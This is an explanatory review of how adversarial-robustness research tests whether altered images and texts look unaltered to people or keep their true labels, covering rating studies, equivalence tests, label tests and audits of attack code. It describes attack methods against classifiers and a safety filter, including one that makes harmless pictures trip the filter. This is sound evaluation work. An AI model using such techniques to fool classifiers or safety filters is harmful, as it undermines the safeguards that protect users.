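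Changed lighting is similar to a photo filter, because people who see only the posted portrait don't know what the lighting was when it was taken. For users who don't want their portraits relit, AIR has a setting that keeps the lighting closer to the original but gives less protection.

With a rating scale, the researcher can estimate d′ more than once from the same answers. Counting only a rating of 5 as "altered" gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, counting 4 and 5 gives another, and so on down the scale. If the model behind d′ is right, every pair should give about the same d′, while c changes. Widely different values of d′ would suggest that a single d′ doesn't describe the data well. Readers can run this check if a paper publishes how often people chose each rating, separately for clean and altered images.

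### Six attacks under controlled conditions

The most careful test of this kind comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework that other researchers can use to test their own attacks. It covers attacks with no norm budget, such as those that recolour a photograph. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on these attacks either didn't evaluate how the images look or relied on automatic measures. Studies that did ask people usually left out an important part of a sound experiment, such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants they needed.

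Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example begins with an original image x that the model classifies correctly, and an alteration that no norm limits. The altered image x′ then has to meet three conditions:

1. People give x′ the same label as x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. People's ratings of how modified the images look, written R, differ by at most a tolerance Δ on average:

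|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

Fazlija and colleagues call the third condition "Δ-imperceptibility", but it defines inconspicuousness, because the raters judge images one at a time. The standard for x′ is the collection the original came from, not an ideal natural photograph. ImageNet contains many old photographs with low resolution and odd lighting, so an altered image with the same defects should not count as suspicious.

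The third condition uses averages, which can hide differences between images. Suppose real photographs have an average rating of 0.9, on a scale where higher means more real. If half of an attack's images were rated 1.8 and the other half 0, the attack would match that average even though people doubted the second half. Anyone using the definition should therefore also check the spread of the ratings.

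The experiments had 346 participants from Prolific, split between six attacks, with at least 50 per attack. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task by finding the altered image in at least five out of six pairs. They then rated 106 single images on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Of these, 50 were real photographs from ImageNet, 50 came from a single attack, and six were attention checks.

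The software drew the images at random from a pool of 2,966 real photographs, so participants rarely saw both versions of the same photograph. The chance that an altered image's original was among the real ones a participant saw was 50 in 2,966, so each person saw fewer than one such pair on average. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, participants saw both versions of every picture.

The attacks fall into two families. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, from a simple shift across the whole picture to recolouring separate regions. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use an image generator to make the altered version.

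| Attack | Mean rating, real images | Mean rating, altered images | Gap | Attempts that fooled the model | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% | 89% |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% | 90% |
| NCF | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% | 95% |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% | 89% |
| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% | 29% |
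| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% | 61% |

People rated the altered images well below the real ones for all six attacks. The gap was smallest for AdvPP, which mostly sharpens edges and deforms parts of the background, but AdvPP also fooled the model least often. NCF fooled the model most often, and its images were the easiest for people to recognise as altered. SemAdv, the oldest and simplest attack, had a smaller gap than three of the newer ones.

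The ratings of real images also differed between groups, although the real images all came from the same pool. People who rated AdvPP or ACA images were less sure about the real photographs and spent more than eight seconds on each image, compared with about six in the other groups. When altered images are hard to spot, people begin to doubt the real ones, so researchers need to collect new ratings of clean images for each attack rather than reuse those from an earlier study.

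The study tested attacks on people who were alert to alterations. Its advertisement asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants learned beforehand what kinds of edits to look for. About half of the images they rated were altered, far more than people would expect on a shopping site. People who share a picture because they like it would probably notice less, so an attack can fail this test and still fool them.

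Fazlija and colleagues also ran the attacks against a model trained to resist noise of up to 4/255, so the attacks may have had to make larger changes than they would against an ordinary model. They suggest that this is one reason why some of their altered images look worse than the examples in the original papers, and that another is that those examples were chosen strategically. The results are strong evidence that people notice these attacks when the target is a resistant model, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with ordinary models to show whether the same is true of them.

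### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

With ratings, as with scores in a forced-choice test, a study can miss a real difference, and the smallest and noisiest studies are the most likely to do so. Finding no difference therefore doesn't prove that people notice nothing.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes the largest gap that would still count as negligible, which in SCOOTER is 0.2 points on the rating scale. The starting assumption is that the true gap is larger than this, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. Since the gap could be too large in either direction, Fazlija and colleagues use two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above +0.2 and the other to rule out a gap below −0.2. The researcher may claim equivalence only if both are ruled out. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval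 for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

Two hypothetical studies show how the tests differ. In the small study, real images score 0.3 points higher than altered images, with a standard error of 0.2. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.13). But the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.63, so the gap could be three times the margin, and the study doesn't support a claim of equivalence. In the large study, the gap is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. An ordinary test finds a significant difference (p is about 0.046), but the 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, so the gap is real but negligible by the chosen margin.

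For each of the six attacks, the test against a gap above +0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. Fazlija and colleagues report that the tests were not significant and conclude that people rated real images higher by more than the margin. The conclusion is right, but a failed test alone would not justify it, since an equivalence test can also fail for lack of data. The size of the gaps, between 1.1 and 2.7 points, and the p-values support it, because p-values so close to 1 mean that a test in the other direction would have been highly significant.

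The result depends on the margin, which Fazlija and colleagues based on their first three experiments. They repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of real images varied between groups. In the most variable experiment, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or a little less than 0.2 on either side of the average. A gap of 0.2 is therefore about as large as the differences between groups rating real photographs.

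This is a sensible default, but it reflects the noise in the measurement, not how large a gap an attacker can tolerate. A gap of 0.2 would arise if people rated 95% of altered images like real ones and the other 5% "definitely modified" instead of "definitely real". An attacker who needs a single picture to get past a guard might accept that, but one who plants a thousand pictures in a training set would have about fifty blatant fakes among them. A curator who found a few of these might throw out everything from the same source.

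A researcher can instead take the margin from the scenario, for instance by deciding how many extra accusations the attacker could tolerate. The margin also determines how much data the study needs. Suppose people flag 12% of clean images, and the researcher wants to show that they flag altered ones at most 5 percentage points more often. If the true rates are equal, the study needs about 725 independent judgements of clean images and as many of altered ones to have an 80% chance of showing this. Fifty answers from one person give less information than fifty answers from different people, because one person's answers reflect the same habits. SCOOTER's analysis accounts for this, and for images that everyone finds odd, by using a model that gives each participant and each image its own tendency to score high or low.

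### Image scores and GPT-4o as substitutes for people

One SCOOTER study with human participants costs about £215, so automatic measures are an appealing alternative. Many attack papers report such a measure of how far the altered image is from the original. Liu and colleagues compared 24 of these measures with their participants' answers. Eleven correlated strongly with how often people detected each attack when they had the original, but none did when they lacked it. The correlation for the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of noise, weakened from −0.82 when people had the original to −0.59 when they had clean examples and −0.48 when they had no reference.

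That makes sense, because these measures compare an image with its original, and the people in the last two groups couldn't. A filtered photo scores badly on them but still doesn't look suspicious. The measures did better when Liu and colleagues looked only at noise attacks, where a greater distance means more visible grain. A low distance is therefore some evidence that people won't suspect a noisy image, but a high distance is little evidence that they will suspect an image altered in another way.

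Fazlija and colleagues tried measures that compare a set of altered images with a set of real ones, as researchers do when they evaluate image generators. A combination of these and a few other measures ranked NCF first and AdvPP and ACA last, nearly the reverse of the human ranking. The best single measure they found scores one image at a time, but its correlation with the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3.

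They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, to rate every image on the same five-point scale, with instructions based on those given to participants. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real. For four of the six attacks, it rated about nine in ten altered images as modified, in broad agreement with people. But it rated only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's as modified. It gave AdvPP's images an average rating of 0.50, while people gave them −0.52.

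The model thus did worst on the two attacks with the smallest gaps in the human ratings, where a reliable test would matter most. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it as a rough first check, which costs under $5 for a full set of images. It can save a researcher from paying to test people on a plainly conspicuous attack. If the images pass, the researcher still has to ask people. The same would be true of a newer model until someone compares its ratings with human ones on attacks as subtle as AdvPP.

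## Testing whether the true label survived

These ratings don't measure what people think a picture depicts. Everyone may still recognise a heron in a photograph with obviously wrong colours, while an altered 3 may now look like a 5 without anyone suspecting a change. Clean-label poisoning and most robustness tests require the true label to survive, and checking that means asking people to label the altered images.

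### How to ask for a label

1. Show each altered input on its own, without the original, the original's label or the model's answer.
2. Offer the full list of classes and a way to answer "unclear".
3. Decide beforehand how many people will label each input, and what share of them must agree before their answer counts as the true label.
4. Have the same people label clean inputs from the same source, mixed in at random.
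5. Report how many altered inputs kept their label, how many gained a different one, and how many have no agreed label.

People who have just seen the original picture of a heron will look for a heron in the altered one, and may find it where a newcomer would not, so the altered picture should be labeled by people who haven't seen the original.

Giving people an "unclear" option separates recognition from luck. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a simple screen with one enlarged picture, a button for each class and a "Cannot tell" button. Without the "Cannot tell" button, people who recognise nothing have to guess, and with ten classes they are right a tenth of the time. If 19% of their answers are correct, they may have recognised only 10% of the pictures, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19.

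Another way is to ask annotators whether they can still answer the question from the altered example, and then what the answer is. *INFACT* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, did this with three annotators who did not know the correct answers, using 200 examples of each kind of alteration. For adversarial noise, 98.5% were still answerable and 99.5% kept their label. The second figure can only exceed the first if it leaves out the unanswerable examples, so about 98% of all the noisy videos kept their label. A reader needs to know which of these percentages a paper is reporting.

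The people who label the altered inputs also need to label the clean ones, because the labels that come with a dataset can be wrong. If the original label was wrong, a different label for the altered picture does not show that the alteration changed the true one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much wrong labels can matter even without an attack. It corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, and compared 22 image-and-text models with ordinary classifiers of similar ImageNet accuracy. On average, the 22 models scored 3.7 points below the level expected from those classifiers with the old labels and 2.1 points above it with the new ones. In the half of the collection that people had corrected, the average rose only from −12.5 to −8.4, so the reversal depends on the other half, where the candidate labels came partly from an image-and-text model.

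### Specks on handwritten digits

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used the two-question method on MNIST digits in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Their attack finds the pair of pixels that would most raise the network's score for a chosen wrong digit while lowering its scores for the others, and turns both fully white. It repeats this until the network returns the wrong digit or 14.5% of the pixels have changed. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts and changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

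The researchers recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk and asked about each image whether it was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Answers that called it a digit | Answers that named the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed (112 pixels) | 95% | 90% |
| More pixels changed | Not given | 71% |

People misread about one in ten of the altered digits, but they also misread nearly 5% of the originals, so the attack accounts for only about half of the errors. When the researchers changed pixels by up to 70% of the full range instead of turning them white, people did about as well as they had on the originals.

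Papernot and colleagues also conclude that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", but their questions could not have shown this, since a person can see white specks all over a 4 and still call it a 4. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, later showed 200 people 100 digits altered in this way and asked which other digit a machine had mistaken each one for. Of the 200, 89% picked the machine's answer more often than chance, and the group as a whole did so on 73% of the images. They could hardly have done this without seeing the specks. People's apparent agreement with the machine therefore depends on the question, and people in a label test should be asked what the picture shows.

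The 2015 study has two further weaknesses. Its three groups had 74, 184 and 203 members, which adds up to 461 people rather than 349, perhaps because some people joined more than one group. Its percentages also pool all the images, so a result of 90% correct could mean that one person in ten was wrong about every digit, or that everyone was wrong about one digit in ten. In the second case, a tenth of the altered digits have changed class, and a model that gives the new class is correct. To tell these cases apart, researchers need several answers for each image and a rule for combining them.

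### Requiring everyone to agree

The strictest rule comes from a contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). Defenders submit models that label a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers may submit any picture, not just a slightly altered version of an existing one, and they win if a model confidently gives the wrong answer. Because there is no original picture to take the true label from, people have to supply it.

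At least three people review each submitted picture, answering separately whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. The picture counts only if every reviewer answers "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other. "Definitely" also means that the reviewer is confident no other reviewer would disagree. The object must fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off or hidden, and must not be a toy, painting or other depiction. Defenders can appeal to a review board if they find an accepted picture ambiguous.

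This rule rejects many pictures that most people would label correctly, but that hardly hinders an attacker, since each team may submit up to ten pictures a day. Wrongly accepting a picture would be worse, because a single confident mistake defeats a defence.

Requiring three reviewers to agree can still let ambiguous pictures through. If 80% of people would call a picture a bird, three reviewers would all say so about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Asking reviewers to predict whether others would agree helps, because a reviewer who sees a bird may still expect someone to object. With many reviewers, the same rule can reject clear pictures. If each answer has a 2% chance of being careless, 40 reviewers would all agree on a perfectly clear picture only 45% of the time. A study that measures how often labels change therefore needs a rule that tolerates some disagreement.

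### When the label changes and the model doesn't

Tramèr and colleagues, who turned the 3 into a 5 and used a 70% rule for labels, distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. In a sensitivity-based example, the model changes its answer after a change of at most ε, which is the customary definition. An invariance-based example x* of an original x meets these conditions instead:

1. f(x*) = f(x): the model keeps its answer.
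2. 𝒪(x*) ≠ 𝒪(x), and 𝒪(x*) is a proper class: people see a different class, and not just a mess.
3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the change is within the budget.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that changes its true label. A model trained to keep its prediction constant within a radius larger than ε*(x) will give the old label to an input that now belongs to another class. With a smaller radius, the model may still misclassify inputs beyond that radius whose true label hasn't changed. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. In one version they replaced the bird with a pineapple, and in another they added faint random noise with the same L2 size. A model whose prediction stays constant under every change of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the prediction can vary at that distance, the model may misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

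A better distance does not easily solve the problem, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance aligned with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if, for any input x, every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class. With such a distance, anyone could label a new input correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and returning the label of the nearest one, because the example from the right class would always be nearest. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier f could define the distance between two inputs as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise, and this distance is aligned.

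The proof covers only distances that order all inputs correctly. A defender can still use a crude distance with a budget small enough that the label doesn't change, but this leaves out larger changes that also keep the label, such as most photo filters.

### The digit experiment

To test how small a change can alter an image's true label, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits and, for each, rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match. For the L0 version, they copied over only the clusters of pixels needed to change the digit, about 25 pixels in the successful cases. For the L∞ version, they moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most ε, set to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77 or 102 out of 255), which are common budgets for MNIST. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced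 the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

| Images | Share for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so confusion about ordinary handwriting can't explain the changes.

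The gap between 37% and 88% shows the limit of any automated search, since a person changed the digit within the same budget far more often than the software did. If people label the images from one attack and find that all kept their labels, that is evidence about that attack, but it doesn't show that every image in the norm ball keeps its label.

The individual labels are less certain than the table suggests. Forty people labeled 50 altered digits each, which gave 2,000 answers for at least 350 images, or at most five or six per image. With five answers, a 70% rule requires four to agree. If people were evenly split between the old digit and one new one, at least four of five would choose the new digit by chance about 19% of the time. With 20 answers per image, the new digit would reach 70% about 6% of the time. The counts for the L0 attack also contain a small error, since the images with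 a new label (55), the old label (34) and no agreed label (18) add up to 107.

The researchers compared models' predictions with the people's labels on the images that had changed class. An ordinary, undefended model gave the new label for 51% of the images made with the automated attack at ε = 0.4. A model called Binary-ABS, which had 60% accuracy under attack at this budget in previous work, gave the new label for only 8%. Among models trained on attacked images, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. On the images made at ε = 0.3, a model trained at ε = 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

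Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, a model would return the original label for every image within ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested that model on all 100 automated images, including those that had kept their class, and it agreed with people on 63% of them (their introduction gives 60%). It agreed on 12% of the handmade images. A model that never changed its answer would get the same results, because people had changed their answers on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these images.

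Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial dataset to explain how a model can be so insensitive and still score well on ordinary digits. One number in each input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second number is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general. Cleaning the data removes unusual cases, and the second number then matches the label, say, 95% of the time. A model that uses only the second number is right on 95% of the dataset, even if an attacker can change each number by up to 0.99, because that is not enough to flip the sign of a 1. But the attacker can flip the sign of the first number in any input, which changes the true label while the model's answer stays the same.

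The number of bright pixels has a similar role in MNIST. It shouldn't determine whether a digit is an 8, but because the dataset's digits are centred and straightened, it predicts 8s quite well, even under large perturbations. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training images, the models agreed with people more often. Models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

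### Tiny photographs at the usual budget

The result may not carry over to photographs, because MNIST budgets are so large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their best model correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under a standard set of four attacks. They then examined the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong.

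Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then did the same for the clean versions. On average they did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. About 39% of these were "deceptive", meaning most labellers chose the same wrong label as the model. The rest did not clearly show anything.

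The rule is lenient, since an image passes if one person confidently sees a cat and everyone else sees a dog. A 70% rule would have found more images without an agreed label. But validity depends only on the attacked version, so the 727 may include blurry photographs that people couldn't label even before the attack. Three colleagues are also a small and unusual panel. For the often-quoted estimate that people would score 90.46% on all the attacked test images, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, though nobody labelled them.

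Even so, 727 images are 7% of the test set, and the deceptive ones alone are nearly 3%. The 8/255 budget is therefore less safe on CIFAR-10 than it looks on larger photographs. CIFAR-10 classes include pairs such as cat and dog or deer and horse, which a few pixels can separate in images this small.

The list of classes matters for the same reason. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs overlaid with conspicuous geometric patterns and got more than 93% right at every level of difficulty. There were 25 photographs at each level, drawn from ten classes chosen to look different. People might find it much harder to name a dog's breed under the same pattern.

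A short list of classes can also push people towards the attacker's label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience agreed with the attacker's label for pictures such as a house that an attack had made a model classify as a road. But the audience chose from a limited set of classes, and the note gives no counts, so it is little more than a reason to test such attacks properly.

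Robust classifiers are poor substitutes for human labellers on difficult images, even though their training makes them ignore small changes as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested this on 1,008 generated images designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree. The four classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of other people predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images designed to divide other models, the classifiers did better than chance but still worse than people. Although the images were deliberately difficult, the result is still relevant because attacked images are difficult too.

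### Whether an invisible change can alter the label

If a changed picture passes the side-by-side test, people can't tell it from the original, so they will nearly always give both the same label when the original is clear. This can't be true of all pictures, so the label sometimes needs a separate test.

Suppose that any two pictures which people can't tell apart have the same true label. Take a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck of the same size, and move every colour value of the cat one step out of 255 towards the truck. After at most 255 such moves, the cat has become the truck. Call the pictures along the way x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on up to x₂₅₅. Neighbouring pictures differ by at most 1/255, a budget at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants missed nearly all the noise even though they were looking for it. By the assumption, then,

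𝒪(x₀) = 𝒪(x₁) = 𝒪(x₂) = … = 𝒪(x₂₅₅),

and the truck is a cat. Since it isn't, at least one pair of neighbours must look the same and have different labels. The argument works because "looks the same as" doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, while "has the same label as" does.

Allowing "unclear" as a label changes where the break occurs. Many people would decline to label the mixtures of cat and truck in the middle of the chain, so the labels may run from "cat" to "unclear" to "truck". Some picture labelled "cat" is then next to one labelled "unclear", so an invisible change can remove a picture's clear label without giving it another.

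Real answers also change gradually. The share of people who answer "cat" falls from nearly everyone to nobody over many steps, and a 70% rule turns this slope into a cliff, with 71% on one side and 69% on the other. Signal detection theory limits how far the share can fall in one step. If a share p of people give the original its label, and d′ between the original and the altered picture is known, then at least this share should give the altered picture the same label:

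Φ(z(p) − d′)

Suppose d′ is 0.95, the customary visibility threshold. If 99.9% of people give the original picture a certain label, at least 98% will give the altered picture the same label. If 95% choose the label for the original, at least 76% will choose it for the altered picture, but if only 70% do, the share could fall to about a third. These figures assume that the model behind d′ holds and that people get no more information from the pictures when they label them than when they compare them.

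When the original image is clear, a strict indistinguishability test makes a label test almost unnecessary. The exception is an image whose label people barely agree on before it is altered. An attacker who can choose the starting image can look for such cases, and a test set of blurry thumbnails may contain many. Having people label the clean images identifies them.

Researchers have also tested whether faint perturbations made to mislead models influence people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several experiments in which they did, including those of Elsayed and colleagues (2018) and Veerabadran and colleagues (2023). They report that Elsayed and colleagues misled people only when they had limited time to classify the images, but that Gaziv and colleagues (2023) could mislead people with small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs, of a size that researchers often describe as mostly unnoticeable.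 These changes misled people more effectively when the attacked network had been trained to be robust, and extra time didn't always help people find the right class.

A perturbation can influence people's answers without changing the label. If it raises the share of people who answer "cat" for a picture of a dog from 2% to 8%, it has clearly influenced them, but the picture is still a dog by any of the rules above. Such results refute the claim that these perturbations have no effect on people. To show that labels change, a study has to count the pictures whose agreed answer changed. As in visibility tests, the time participants are given should match the attack scenario.

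### Meaning and grammar in altered text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sentences are never entirely indistinguishable. A colour value in an image can change by one step without anyone noticing, but the smallest visible change to a text is a different character, which a reader can find by comparing the two versions. Apart from tricks such as hidden text, a test that rejected any visible difference would reject every altered text, so researchers usually require that the meaning stays the same.

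A text's meaning and its label don't always change together. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its label. An attack can also change the meaning and keep the label, as when it turns praise for a film's plot into praise for its music and the review stays positive. A researcher who only needs to check the label should show people the altered review without the original and ask whether it is positive.

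Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its prediction. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. Earlier studies had asked how similar the two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's alterations, a "riveting" film with a romantic "ride" became a "baffling" one with a sappy "motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the altered text.

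A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's alterations and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown real and altered film reviews one at a time told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then made TextFooler stricter by requiring much closer similarity between each word and its replacement, and between the original and altered sentences. They based the similarity limits on human ratings and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error.

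| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Attacks that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

Most of the original successes thus depended on changes that people didn't think preserved the meaning. The lower success rates may make the classifiers look more robust than they are, since strict limits also exclude some good synonyms.

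The problem persists in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which describes an attack that replaces or removes words. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of the altered texts they checked kept their meaning, while 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense. The replacement words came from a language model that predicts what fits the context, and an antonym often fits as well as the original word. In fact-checking, an antonym can turn a false claim into a true one. The judges saw texts from only one dataset, and nearly all of them came from attacks on a single hardened model, so the 7% may not be typical of the attack.

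Attacks try thousands of candidate sentences and can't ask people about each one, so they use a second model, S, to score how similar in meaning the altered text is to the original. The attack accepts any text that scores above some threshold. But S is also a neural network and makes mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. An attack changed "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down". The classifier rightly changed its answer, but S rated the two sentences as similar, so the attack would count as a success against the classifier.

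To measure how often this can happen, Morris attacked S directly. He replaced at least three words in a sentence with antonyms and checked whether the score stayed above the threshold. He compared this with ordinary attacks on classifiers, using 100 examples from each of three datasets and two versions of S. The ordinary attacks succeeded more than twice as often as the attacks on S, which suggests that most reported successes are not due to errors in S. But antonyms are only one way to cause errors in S, so there may be more than he found. For all nine classifiers, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares whole sentences, separated valid from invalid changes better than BERTScore, which compares sentences word by word. However, BERTScore had done better than sentence encoders in earlier tests on paraphrases.

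A model can filter candidates during the search, but people have to check a sample of what it accepts. *EST-PRM* (2026) follows this practice for altered mathematical solutions, which it uses to test models that grade each step. Three expert annotators, who knew neither the type of attack nor the grades, judged 500 of the 5,000 altered solutions. Their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Padding a solution with extra steps preserved the final answer in 99.2% of cases and kept the reasoning valid in 96.4%. The researchers removed invalid solutions before computing their results, leaving 4,687.

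## Checking what a robustness paper actually measured

*EST-PRM* removed altered solutions that annotators judged invalid before scoring any model. The usual image robustness benchmarks skip this step and compare the model's answer with the original image's label, even if people would label the altered image differently. A reader can work out which criterion a paper tested by answering five questions.

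1. How do the researchers describe the altered inputs?
2. What limit does their attack code place on the alteration?
3. With which label do they compare the model's answer?
4. If they tested people, what did they ask?
5. Which attack do they give as the reason for the work, and what would that attack require?

In a consistent paper, all five answers point to the same criterion.

### Five answers from one paper

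The answer at almost every step is of a different kind for the attack by Shi and colleagues, in which harmless pictures set off a safety filter.

| Question | Answer | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The altered picture is visually indistinguishable from the original | Indistinguishable |
| Limit | No colour value moves by more than 8 or 16 steps out of 255 | None; this is a distance |
| Label | The attack succeeds if the filter calls the picture unsafe | Label-preserving, since rejecting the picture is a mistake only if it is still harmless |
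| Test on people | None | None |
| Scenario | Strangers download the picture and use it in their own requests | Inconspicuous |

The paper's formal definition calls the norm limit itself an "imperceptibility constraint", which makes the first two answers look like one. The main result still holds after the audit, because faint noise is very unlikely to turn a landscape into a violent scene. Only the claim that people can't see the noise has to be dropped.

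Defence papers have the same problem. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) describes adversarial noise as visually imperceptible, but its attack only projects the image back into a permitted set of pixel values after each step. Its motivating examples include self-driving cars and biometric authentication, but someone who covers a stop sign or unlocks a stolen phone doesn't have to hide the change from a person who can compare it with the original.

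Other papers use the same kind of limit but justify it differently. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes, then notes that researchers commonly limit them with a norm. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) is more careful, defining them by the norm limit alone and adding that this "often" makes the change imperceptible. *RobustBench* (2020), the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, justifies its limits by label preservation. It uses budgets from earlier work that should be small enough for every altered image to keep its true label.

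Researchers who report a *RobustBench* score and call the changes invisible are therefore using a budget chosen for one criterion to support another.

### What the attack code allowed

Sometimes the code doesn't enforce the stated budget. In 2024, a team attacked a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. The team reported cutting the defence's accuracy to nearly zero within the 8/255 budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two designers, could not reproduce this and explained why in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

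The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to 8 out of 255 intensity levels, measured from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. When Fort ran the code, the largest change from the original was about 15.8 levels after the second round and 23.6 after the third. After 20 rounds it could reach 160, which is enough noise to hide the picture.

The attackers confirmed the mistake and published a corrected evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). With the limit enforced, their attacks reduced the defence's accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The defence was still much weaker than its designers had reported, but its accuracy did not fall to zero. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100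 for a stronger version of the defence and called that figure preliminary.

A reader who has the attacked pictures can check whether they stay within the stated budget ε by computing the largest pixel difference between each picture and its original. If any difference exceeds ε, the score wasn't measured within that budget.

Correct code can only ensure that an attack stays within its stated budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, limits all attacks to a maximum change of 8/255 unless otherwise specified. The budget is clear, but a reader has to look elsewhere for evidence of whether people notice the changes or would still give the altered inputs the same labels.

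### The label behind the score

Gilmer and colleagues write out the quantity that nearly all defence papers they surveyed had reported. The attack first looks for the change that most increases the model's error L on the label y, within the budget:

δ_adv = argmax L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The robust error is then the average, over test inputs x and their labels y, of

1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y )

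Here f is the model, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the attack produces a wrong answer for 300 of 1,000 inputs, the robust error is 30% and the robust accuracy is 70%.

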